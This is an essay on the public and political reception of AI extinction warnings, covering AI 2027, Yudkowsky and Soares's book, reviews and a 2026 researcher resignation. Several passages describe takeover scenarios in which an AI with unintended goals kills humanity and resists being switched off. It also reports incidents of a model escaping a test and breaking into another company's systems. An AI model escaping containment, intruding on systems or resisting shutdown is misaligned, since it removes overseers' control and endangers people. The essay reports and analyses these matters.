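Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the team that wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). The team expects superhuman AI to have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. In their story, AI systems begin to automate AI research in 2027, progress speeds up, and the United States and China race each other. Readers choose between two endings. In one, people slow development in time to avoid disaster. In the other, an AI that had seemed trustworthy kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

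The year in the title, 2027, was the authors' most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The psychologist Pinker (2026) acknowledges this in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay attacking the forecast. A hypothetical forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, and spread the other 65% over later years. That makes 2027 the most likely single year, even though the forecaster sees an 80% chance of a later date.

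The details of the story are less certain still. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, one of the co-authors recalled that the team had given its guess about the AI's exact goals perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He said any specific guess was unlikely to be right because those goals are so hard to predict. The numerical forecasts are in appendices on the same website, so someone reading for the story can miss them.

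In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. By superintelligence they mean an AI that is better than any human at almost every mental task. They want an international treaty to stop all research that could produce one, backed by monitoring of powerful chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

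Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and security site Lawfare, sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do. Training a system to succeed also trains it to act as if it wants things, as a chess program does when it protects its queen. But its goals may not be the ones its makers intended. Evolution, for example, selected humans for survival and reproduction, and they ended up craving ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to acquire similarly unintended goals, to have little use for people, and to win any conflict with them as easily as a modern army would defeat cavalry from 1825.

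Alexander and Yudkowsky, the two best-known rationalists among the authors, give very different odds of an AI catastrophe. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. A reader could therefore accept the first warning and reject the second without thinking about rationalists.

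### How the authors introduced themselves

The *AI 2027* team supported its forecast with trend data, war games, expert comments, experience at OpenAI and its members' past success at forecasting. According to the biographies on its website, Kokotajlo's earlier predictions about AI held up well, and Lifland ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the RAND think tank. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy and did research at MIRI, and Romeo Dean was studying at Harvard. Alexander is listed last, as a "blogger extraordinaire" who volunteered to make the writing more engaging.

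This order fits Kokotajlo's view that people may listen more to professors than to "nerdy weirdos". It may also simply reflect who did the work, since Alexander didn't produce the forecasts. A record of correct predictions is also a better reason to trust a forecast than a popular blog is.

The British publisher's biography of Yudkowsky describes him as a founding researcher of AI alignment with more than twenty years of influential work. It mentions MIRI and *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential people in AI, but not LessWrong or rationalists. The omission is more noticeable here because he started the forum. The actor Stephen Fry supplied a long endorsement, which will matter more to most bookshop customers than any mention of a forum.

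The book also leaves out much of what Yudkowsky hopes for in the long run. The magazine Arc describes him and Soares as playing down their transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, to build a broad coalition against current AI research. Soares compared their approach to being in a car heading for a cliff, when the only sensible thing to shout is "stop". People can agree on the need to stop even if they disagree about what humanity should eventually become.

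Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, took a harsher view in the New Statesman, a left-wing British magazine. He thought the plan was to "sane-wash" Yudkowsky for airport book buyers by removing his wilder opinions and his links to awful people. His evidence was that the book no longer mentions nuclear strikes on data centres. But Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time* called for a halt enforced even at some risk of nuclear war, and the book still proposes bombing data centres at that risk, so he hardly softened the opinion that did most to make him controversial.

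### Six reviews of the book

To see whether reviewers held the association against Yudkowsky and Soares, we compared six reviews of their book, including those by Kraus and Watkins. Ball's *The end is nigh* (2025) appeared in The Spectator, a conservative British weekly, and Paul Wood's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* appeared in its World edition. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* ran in Reason, an American libertarian magazine, and McLauchlan's *Book of the Day* (2025) ran in the New Zealand Listener. We chose this small sample by hand, and it covers only the book.

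| Review | Verdict | Mention of rationalists | Does the verdict rest on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watkins, New Statesman | Hostile | Dismissive: "an often racist cult" | Partly |
| Ball, The Spectator | Hostile | Neutral about the movement, hostile about the Zizians | No |
| Reason | Hostile | Neutral, in a sentence about LessWrong | No |
| Kraus, Lawfare | Respectful but unconvinced | None | No |
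| McLauchlan, New Zealand Listener | Doubtful but worried | Neutral, only about the Harry Potter novel | No |
| Wood, The Spectator's World edition | Favourable | Neutral, only about the Harry Potter novel | No |

Five of the six reviewers used the word "rationalist", but two used it only to describe Yudkowsky's version of Harry Potter. Three mentioned the community, including one who dismissed it and based part of his verdict on it.

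Watkins comes closest to showing that the label damages credibility. He admitted that he couldn't tell whether AI would one day kill everyone, but argued that Yudkowsky's book was really about Yudkowsky's own fear of death, which Watkins traced to the loss of a younger brother in 2004. He called Yudkowsky's acquaintances pretentious, cult-like and interested in race science. He also cited a calculation he attributed to Alexander, in which one journalist's reduced productivity led to the loss of 54 billion future lives, as an example of the thinking rationalists and effective altruists take seriously. Watkins treated Yudkowsky's acquaintances as a reason not to take his claim about AI seriously, and barely discussed whether the claim was true.

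Even so, Watkins might have written a similar review about an author with no ties to LessWrong. He was at least as annoyed by Yudkowsky's famous admirers, including Peter Thiel, an early funder of MIRI, and Sam Altman, who has suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. He also objected to the length of Yudkowsky's writing. The Harry Potter novel is 661,619 words long.

Ball made the more damaging connection. He told his readers that the novel had inspired both Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and "Ziz", whose followers he called an "extremist rationalist cult". He also described the founders of effective altruism as members of the rationalist movement, a common confusion. But his verdict on the book would stand without any mention of rationalists. He found its parables as deep as a school play about road safety. He thought that the book skipped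 the most important step, explaining why safeguards would inevitably fail, and that its plan for enforcing a ban could start a nuclear war.

Ball also cited Yudkowsky's past as a reason to listen to him. He wrote that people who scream that the sky is falling can usually be ignored, but Yudkowsky had taken superintelligence seriously before almost anyone else, and Altman credited him with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Much of that influence came through the rationalist community, so the association gave Ball a reason to take the authors seriously as well as a way to attack them.

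Reason's reviewer mentioned rationalists mainly to explain Yudkowsky's influence on wealthy donors. The reviewer's main objection was to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. The reviewer thought that including "steering" assumed what they needed to prove, since Google Maps can predict a journey time without driving the car. The reviewer also called the proposed ban "astoundingly casual authoritarianism", but Reason is a libertarian magazine and would probably have objected to such a ban whoever proposed it.

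Kraus was almost as unpersuaded but never mentioned rationalists. He thought the book left unsettled how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would win, and what would happen before anyone built one. In the book's fictional scenario, for example, a company trains an AI called Sable that is capable of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Kraus found it implausible that the makers of such a system would do no real safety testing and that nobody would suspect an AI of causing a plague. He concluded that sceptics had not won the argument either, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

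All three hostile reviewers mentioned the community, and none of the other three did. If hostility and mentioning the community were unrelated, this exact split would occur by chance one time in 20. This is weak evidence of a link, because the sample isn't random and the result changes if Kraus counts as hostile. Knowing about the community may turn reviewers against a book, but reviewers who already dislike a book may also look for embarrassing facts about its authors.

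Most of these reviewers found other details about Yudkowsky more memorable than the label. Four of the six mentioned his Harry Potter novel, while three mentioned the rationalist community. Ball added "yes, really" when he brought up the novel. Wood described Yudkowsky as a bear of a man in a fedora or a glittering gold top hat. McLauchlan placed him among Silicon Valley's druids, fascists, vegans and anarcho-capitalists, a much broader group than LessWrong. Reviewers would probably find a writer with Yudkowsky's history eccentric even if nobody had ever called him a rationalist.

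Wood's article also shows how little some journalists know or care about who has adopted the label. One of the experts he consulted for the September article, Scott Aaronson, had announced in June that he was a rationalist, but Wood introduced him only as a professor in Texas. Aaronson supported regulation and safety testing, and put the risk of AI killing everyone at 2% or higher, but said that a pause now was politically impossible. Wood used him as a moderate academic between Soares and the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, who called the whole scenario "crap". Adopting the label evidently did not keep Aaronson from being given this role.

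### Criticism from allies and from the industry

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people close to the community. In *More Was Possible*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Collier found the book more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing but much less coherent, with examples that didn't quite make sense. Applying Yudkowsky's own standards, she complained that both men were unable to "update their priors". The AI policy newsletter Transformer took the warning seriously, but its *Book Review* called the book a chore to read. These critics were not prejudiced against an unfamiliar subculture, so the book itself must account for at least some of the bad reviews.

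Alexander also reviewed it, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. He recalled asking MIRI why he should fund it when rival groups had Harvard graduates or Geoffrey Hinton on their side, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". He described its staff as loosely organised weird people, one of whom nobody could persuade to stop wearing a sparkly top hat in public. The remark about the hat is affectionate, coming from a friend, but Wood noticed the hat too. Alexander counted himself among the many people in AI safety who are uncertain and confused.

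*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, the magazine Kelsey Piper had joined, shows how to review a book without bringing in its authors' reputation. The review opens by saying that when a book predicts everyone's death, all that matters is whether the prediction is correct, while admitting that it is tempting to reflect on an author or a cultural moment.

Yudkowsky's community may hurt his reputation more among people who build AI than among reviewers. Gyges reproduces an exchange on X in which somebody asked why senior figures at AI companies so rarely answer Yudkowsky and Soares in public. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that people didn't take the two very seriously, and blamed what he called their "sex cult" and their high horse. But he also called Yudkowsky one of the most powerful philosophers of this century and said that, after suppressing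 his first reaction, he took what Yudkowsky said quite seriously.

This is one person's colourful account, and a simpler explanation is that executives would rather not debate authors who want to shut their companies down. But roon attributed a loss of credibility to how the community lives, which none of the six reviewers did, and he knows the community far better than they do. In Lightcone's case, too, the donor who withdrew knew rationalists well.

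### Readers, viewers and best-seller lists

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the *New York Times* best-seller lists dated 5 October 2025 for hardcover non-fiction and for print and e-books combined. The New Yorker and The Guardian included it among the best books of 2025, while Stephen Marche, in the *New York Times*, compared it to a Scientology manual. BJGP Life also reviewed it for British family doctors, some of whom discussed it in the comments.

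A best-seller list is an imperfect measure of general appeal because it records sales over a short period. A few thousand committed fans who buy a book in its first week can raise its position more than the same number of strangers who buy it over a year. Yudkowsky had such fans from LessWrong and the Harry Potter novel, so his place in the community may well have helped the book onto the list. But they can't explain the attention from reviewers, who were mostly drawn by the large commercial publisher and the alarming title.

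*AI 2027* was free to read online, so it has no sales to compare. It gained attention quickly, in part through journalists who already followed the subject. Roose wrote about it for the *New York Times* on 3 April 2025, and Piper covered it for *Vox*. In his *Atlantic* article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) thought that a long report was harder to dismiss than the brief statements and open letters of earlier years. He made fun of its "academic ornamentation" (the data, appendices and rambling footnotes) but listed it among the more persuasive ways to make the argument.

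The forecast later lost and regained some credibility for reasons unrelated to its authors' social circle. In December 2025 the team wrote that progress towards fully automated AI research looked slower than it had expected, and newspapers reported that an expert had pushed back the predicted end of the world. In April 2026 the team moved its estimates back towards the original scenario because AI programming tools had improved rapidly. A forecaster who publishes dates will face such coverage with or without the rationalist label.

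Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo then both appeared in the film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. It follows the director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father and wants to know what world his child will live in. Roher and his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, featured more than two dozen people, including Altman, Dario Amodei, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and two prominent critics of the AI industry, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The film opened at Sundance in January 2026, reached American cinemas in March, and got mostly good reviews. It earned only $1.3 million at the box office, probably from a little over 100,000 tickets, but it later went to Netflix, where it could reach a much larger audience.

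Yudkowsky's appearance in the film is modest evidence of his credibility. Roher was looking for people with strong views about AI, and a documentary about whether it might kill everyone would seem incomplete without the person best known for that warning. Still, Roher included both a rationalist and a respectable scientist, and Yudkowsky's presence evidently didn't keep the heads of major AI companies away.

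None of this kept AI extinction at the centre of public discussion. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's podcast interview with Soares, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), appeared three days before the film reached cinemas. According to the episode's introduction, people had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties. The subject returned to the front pages only that September, after a resignation at Anthropic.

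### The vice-president and the senator

Both warnings reached national politicians. Wong reported that Vice-President J. D. Vance had said he had read *AI 2027*. A vice-president is an unusual reader for an online scenario co-written by a blogger, but having read it does not mean he agreed with it. He could also have read it without thinking about rationalists, since the authors introduced themselves by mentioning OpenAI and forecasting contests.

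On 4 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders posted a video from a trip to Silicon Valley, where he had asked people whether AI would become smarter than humans and, if so, whether humanity was in danger. Yudkowsky was among those who answered on camera, and Sanders described the group as "some of the leading AI experts". Gyges, who reproduces the post, also claims that Yudkowsky advises Sanders on AI policy, but the post shows only that they talked.

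This is good evidence that the association doesn't keep people from getting political access. Sanders published the video under his own name, although he or his staff could have found the Harry Potter novel, the 2023 *Time* essay and the cult accusations in a few minutes. He also had more reason than most senators to worry about how a meeting with a famous rationalist might look, because he represents Vermont, where a Border Patrol agent had died in the shootout with Zizians a year earlier.

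Sanders and Vance disagree about almost everything else, which suggests that interest in these warnings wasn't limited to one party. But they are poor guides to how ordinary officials would behave. A senator with a national following can meet whomever he likes, while a junior committee staffer has to justify a recommended witness to a superior. Yudkowsky is also far better known than the average AI safety researcher, and a politician who wants a dramatic warning may accept a reputation that would count against someone offering technical advice.

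### Separating the messenger from the message

The two works differ in too many ways for a comparison of their reception to isolate the effect of the label. *AI 2027* is a scenario with probabilities attached, and a former OpenAI researcher was its public face. The book presents its conclusion as nearly certain, calls for an enforced worldwide ban, and has Yudkowsky's name on the cover. If the book got a harsher reception, any of these differences could explain it.

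A survey experiment could isolate the label's effect here too, by showing people the same warning and changing only the description of its author. If 50% of readers found the warning credible with no description, and 45% did when the author was called "a prominent rationalist", researchers would need about 1,560 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

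Researchers would also have to ask participants what they thought "rationalist" meant. Someone who has never heard of LessWrong may take it to mean an unusually sensible person, and trust the warning more. If the label lowered trust among participants who recognised it and raised trust among the rest, the average could show no effect.

Experiments with other messengers can answer only part of the question. If people more readily believe a warning from a scientist, that shows the value of a scientific credential. Yudkowsky is self-taught and would lack that credential whatever he called himself. The result would support Kokotajlo's preference for professors as spokesmen, but it wouldn't show that people believe a rationalist professor less if he says he is a rationalist.

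A test of the words "effective altruist" would come closer, because outsiders often confuse rationalists with effective altruists. But people who recognise effective altruism may know it mainly from Bankman-Fried's conviction. A fall in trust could be a reaction to his fraud, and might be much smaller for a rationalist with no connection to him.

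## The Coxon resignation and the attacks on rationalists in 2026

Yudkowsky and Alexander were well-known rationalists long before they published their warnings, so reviewers could take that into account from the start. Jacob Coxon was unknown when he warned about AI in September 2026. His connection with rationalists did not become news until nine days later, after members of Congress, the heads of AI companies and the White House had responded to his warning.

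### The resignation and the first reactions

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He worked first at OpenAI and then, from May 2026, at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself.

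Coxon thought the companies' safety research was too weak for the pressure they were under. Stanciuc (2026) makes clear in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the research fake. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

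Coxon added that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. Some sceptics suspect AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Duncan notes that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested. Someone running a publicity campaign for the company would be unlikely to do that, though his decision shows only that Coxon meant what he wrote.

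Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, agreed within hours. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% within a decade. That estimate later made p(doom) a subject for newspaper columns. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building.

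*'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, put the audience for Coxon's posts at 100 million people within two days. By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, which paddo calculated was 28 times as many as Jan Leike got when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Leike had been one of the heads of OpenAI's safety research, whereas Coxon's account had fewer than a hundred followers when he posted.

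Coxon did have help from others in AI safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, had worked with him at OpenAI and had urged him towards the decision on a walk through the Berkeley campus. Kokotajlo and others in the field shared the posts within minutes. Their network owes much to the rationalists, so the association probably helped Coxon, who was then unknown, reach the public. But it can't explain most of the 169 million views. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in August with a similar warning, which apparently drew no comparable response.

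More than two dozen members of Congress said that something had to be done. Elon Musk, who was building a competing AI, called the affair a "psy-op". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but considered talk of "armageddon" irresponsible. The Pentagon's technology chief dismissed the warning on 10 September (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The leaders of rival AI companies called for a slowdown, while President Trump said that a capable president was enough of a guardrail.

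### Coxon's years among London rationalists

On 17 September the Hindustan Times republished a Wall Street Journal profile of Coxon under the title *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026). According to ChinaTechNews' retelling of the profile, *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026), he joined London's rationalist community after leaving Cambridge, where he had studied mathematics. He lived at Newspeak House, a shared house and events venue that attracted several people who later worked in AI. One was Logan Graham, who formerly advised the British prime minister Boris Johnson and now leads Anthropic's tests of national security risks.

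According to the profile, the London community also had some influence in government through Dominic Cummings, who ran the campaign for Brexit and later advised Johnson. Being close to rationalists seems to have been an advantage then. The same friendships seemed less of an advantage in 2026, when journalists wanted to know who had persuaded Coxon that AI might kill everyone.

Coxon answered the question about the label more directly than Anthropic's leaders had answered questions about EA. He said that he identified with rationalist thinking but rejected some practices associated with the movement, such as polyamory and veganism. Many people gave a similarly qualified answer in the LessWrong census by choosing "sorta". Coxon objected more firmly to being called a whistleblower, because he thought he had only said in public what other researchers say in private.

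The profile gives some reason to doubt that Coxon got his fear of AI from rationalists. While still at school, he had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of very capable AI. However, Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's work, so the book was not entirely independent of the rationalists. A year or so later, Coxon watched a program beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. When he resigned, he had known the argument for about ten years and had spent three of them helping to build the systems he now feared.

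The events of 2026 changed Coxon's mind. ChinaTechNews recounts that in July, OpenAI revealed that one of its unreleased models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic soon reported similar incidents, and by late August METR had found that OpenAI's case was worse than people first thought. Coxon raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to safety research, but decided that even this would make him "complicit in the race".

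Coxon's years among rationalists do not seem enough to explain his warning, since they would have led him to give it much earlier. They may still have affected how he interpreted the incidents. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts who looked at the same record wanted tighter oversight but thought panic was unwarranted. Coxon saw an early sign of a machine that people cannot control, but an engineer who has never read Bostrom may see a badly isolated test computer.

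### What critics made of the background

Josh Marshall, the founder of the American political site Talking Points Memo, wrote about the profile on the day it appeared. His article, *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, groups rationalism with EA and with longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a leading moral priority. He considers the popular versions of all three a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas". It gives him "a lot of pause" that so many people who fear extinction come from this world. But he warns that the absurdity of these ideas doesn't mean "AI is fine".

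Marshall also admits that he doesn't know enough to judge the danger himself, which makes his position easier to understand. Someone who cannot check an argument has to rely partly on what they know about the people making it. He had been loosely aware of EA and rationalism for some time but saw no pressing need to learn more. He joked that the name had made for a "rough day for Descartes". That the editor of a national political site was only then reading up on rationalists suggests the label was still niche in much of American journalism in September 2026.

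The technology writers Ed Zitron and Adam Becker and the computer scientist Cal Newport went further and called the warnings the product of a religious cult. Duncan's essay, published the day before Marshall's, describes a scene that makes the comparison easy to understand. In December 2025, nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley music hall for the Secular Solstice. A choir of 28 sang, the chandeliers dimmed one by one, and at the darkest point the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the audience, "Guys… I don't think we're gonna make it." Arnold helps run LessWrong and Lighthaven and has described his role as "village priest".

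A ceremony has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Doctors could hold a service for the victims of the next pandemic and still be right about viruses. The comparison matters more as a claim about social pressure. If a person's friends, housemates and employer all share a belief and meet every winter to mourn together, that person risks a great deal by announcing a change of mind, so outsiders should give less weight to each member's stated belief. Coxon's rationalist friends would approve of his resignation, but he gave up a well-paid job and a block of shares, so his incentives conflicted.

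Duncan's conclusion is more practical than the cult comparison suggests. According to the summary that opens a Chinese translation of his essay, Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), he accepts that Coxon may be sincere but objects that the people who evaluate AI companies and the people they evaluate belong to one circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances, with no rules on conflicts of interest. His remedies are compulsory disclosure of interests, independent repetition of results and outside supervision. People who fear AI could support all three, and adopting them doesn't require deciding whether rationalists are a cult.

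Huxiu's translation brought the story of the rationalists behind the warning to Chinese readers within two days of the original. It has Coxon saying that AI could kill everyone by the end of the century, but he had written "decade".

In October Gyges joined the attack, charging that AI safety hides its origins. Beyond disclosure, he wants officials to deny people political access because of the circle they belong to. His subtitle is "These people shouldn't make policy". As evidence of Yudkowsky's reach, Gyges cites two 2015 conferences that Yudkowsky and Musk both attended, one on AI in Puerto Rico in January and an EA conference in August. Musk co-founded OpenAI that December. Gyges also credits Yudkowsky with introducing two founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor.

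Gyges doesn't resolve a problem that these facts raise for the argument. If a link to Yudkowsky discredits a belief about AI, it should also discredit the belief that superintelligence is possible and worth building, which people at OpenAI and DeepMind partly took from the same circle. Excluding everyone Yudkowsky has influenced would mean excluding much of the AI industry, including some of the people most eager to speed up AI development.

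### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The Trump administration used a different term, "effective altruism". Early in the week of 14 September, a Department of War account on X, @DoWCTO, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would continue to be "AI DOMINANT". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) links to the original post and attributes it to the department. CTO stands for chief technology officer, and the account also posted a television interview with Emil Michael, the under secretary who holds that position.

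In the interview, Michael said that EA and the push for AI safety came from a deep-rooted ideology that was "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, said groups linked to EA were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump called the fear of AI a hoax and compared it to the investigation of his links with Russia. Within days, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a campaign that presented effective altruists as the enemy.

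None of the officials quoted in these reports used the word "rationalist". EA was probably more useful to them because more people had heard of it, mostly through Sam Bankman-Fried, and because its name suggests a concern for strangers, which they could contrast with patriotism. "Americanism, not rationalism" would have puzzled most readers and might have sounded like an attack on reason.

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic is also older than Coxon's resignation. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he was declaring it a risk to the military's supply chain (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). By 10 September 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to Constantin. Hegseth has accused EA of using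 "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Officials held EA against Anthropic, but the dispute was about how far an AI company may restrict the armed forces, and they would have had it with a company that employed no effective altruists.

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) gives further motives. Officials feared falling behind China and worried that slower AI development would hurt a stock market that had risen on AI shares. Attacking EA was a way to discredit public anxiety before it led to laws. EA was also an easy target. In a 2024 survey, 70% of its members leaned left, three-quarters were white and more than two-thirds were male.

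Critics on the left attacked the same movement for nearly opposite reasons. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) wrote that Trump had picked the wrong complaint and that the movement's excesses were far worse than gloom about AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) described it as a creed that Silicon Valley's elite adopted to justify hoarding wealth. Duncan connected rationalists, through their early funder Thiel, with the anti-democratic blogger Curtis Yarvin and Vice-President Vance's office. Left-wing magazines were thus describing these people as a force behind the Trump administration in the same month that the administration named them as its enemy.

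The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to start EA, replied to the Department of War in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026). He pointed out that donors following GiveWell had directed $1.4 billion to charities that GiveWell expects to save over 340,000 lives. He also quoted an accusation in an internal White House memo that the movement was "putting shrimp over families", a reference to its work on animal welfare. Rationalists could not easily make the same defence, because their community has no comparable total of lives saved and the typical reader of Alexander's blog gives much less than 10% of their income to charity.

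### What a shared background can and cannot show

Critics drew two different conclusions from Coxon's background. One was that agreement among AI researchers is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them learned the argument from the same people. This criticism is fair, and a small calculation shows how much it can matter.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious risk of extinction, which is odds of 1 to 9. She hears a warning from three researchers, and judges that each of them is twice as likely to give it if the risk is real as if it isn't. If they reached their views independently, she should double the odds three times, to 8 to 9, or about 47%. If all three are repeating what they learned from one essay, she has heard only one warning and should double the odds once, to 2 to 9, or about 18%.

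Coxon and Hubinger fall somewhere between these cases. Coxon spent years among rationalists, and Hubinger has said that a LessWrong post drew him into his field. But they did different jobs, and both had seen inside Anthropic, so each could have noticed something that contradicted what they had read. Money can also make researchers less independent. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that EA donations increasingly go to other effective altruists.

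The other conclusion, that the warning is false because the people giving it are strange, does not follow even if every accusation against them is true. Suppose the woman decides that rationalists would predict doom whatever the evidence. Their warnings are then no evidence either way, and she should return to her original 10%. To go below 10% because of the warnings, she would need to believe that rationalists are less likely to give them when the danger is real than when it is not, and no critic has argued that. Marshall made the same point without the numbers when he refused to conclude that AI is safe because rationalists have absurd ideas.

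The woman also has evidence that doesn't depend on trusting Yudkowsky or other rationalists. OpenAI itself disclosed that its own model had escaped, though it had good reason not to. On 17 September it announced six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). These incidents fall far short of human extinction, and people can reasonably disagree about what they imply.

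She should be equally careful with the reassurances. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need. The officials who attacked EA in the same week were part of one campaign, so their agreement should count as little more than one opinion. Critics who investigate the backgrounds of people who fear AI, but not of those who dismiss the fear, will get a biased picture even if every fact they report is correct.

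### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker spent that autumn in a long public disagreement with Scott Alexander, mostly about arguments. Pinker had doubted predictions of an AI catastrophe since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. After some posts on social media, Alexander challenged him on X to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in an open letter in *Quillette* on 26 September, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. In November he published another essay on the subject, which takes about 50 minutes to read.

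Pinker opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI wipes out humanity. By then the AI has cured most diseases, ended poverty and raised the Dow Jones index to a million, about 20 times its level when he wrote. It kills people because they have become "too much of an impediment" to its expansion. He points out that 2027 was then about six weeks away. He also notes that, by Alexander's own figures, extinction by AI is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The comparison makes the estimate sound absurd, although the two probabilities are unrelated.

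In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal and does not supply the goal itself. In his view, people who fear a power-hungry AI are projecting human ambition onto a machine. Rationalists agree that intelligence does not supply goals. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis, meaning that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. But rationalists see this as a reason to worry, because an AI may end up with bad goals by accident, and nearly any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. In the scenario they fear, the AI kills people because they are in its way, without any wish to dominate them.

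The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether engineers can give an AI the goals they intend and notice in time when they have failed. Investigating people's living arrangements in Berkeley cannot answer that question. In his subtitle, Pinker lists two of the movement's ideals, altruism and rationality, among his subjects. He also promises there to distinguish "AI safety" from "AI doom", so he is not dismissing everyone who works on the problem. He has written a book in praise of rationality and shares the rationalists' interest in probability and bias.

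He might have been more dismissive of a less prominent forecaster, or not replied at all. Alexander is prominent because of the blog that made him the best-known writer among rationalists, so his association with them helped him get a serious answer here. The answer was hostile to his forecast, but losing an argument about a forecast would not be a harm caused by the label.

### Public opinion and the White House

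The attacks on EA don't seem to have calmed the public, if that was their aim. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She thinks hostility to AI has grown since the administration began its campaign, and wonders whether officials have given EA its biggest platform yet.

The poll can't show that the campaign backfired. Forlini reported it on 23 September, little more than a week after the Department of War's post. In that time people had also heard Coxon's warning, OpenAI's disclosures and AI company heads' calls for a slowdown. Any of these could have raised the figure, and worry might have grown more if officials had said nothing.

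The poll was also about AI, so it didn't measure what people thought of the movement. Singer cites The Economist for the claim that EA has majority support among people familiar with its principles, and contrasts this with Trump's net approval of minus 26%. The comparison is unfair because almost every American has an opinion of the president, whereas people who know EA's principles are a small and unusual group. Most people will also approve of doing as much good as possible when a pollster describes it, but they may feel differently about people who call themselves effective altruists.

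The administration's policy changed little in response to the warnings. On 29 September it presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. That day, Vice-President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). He was the most senior politician known to have read *AI 2027*, but its argument had not persuaded him to support regulation.

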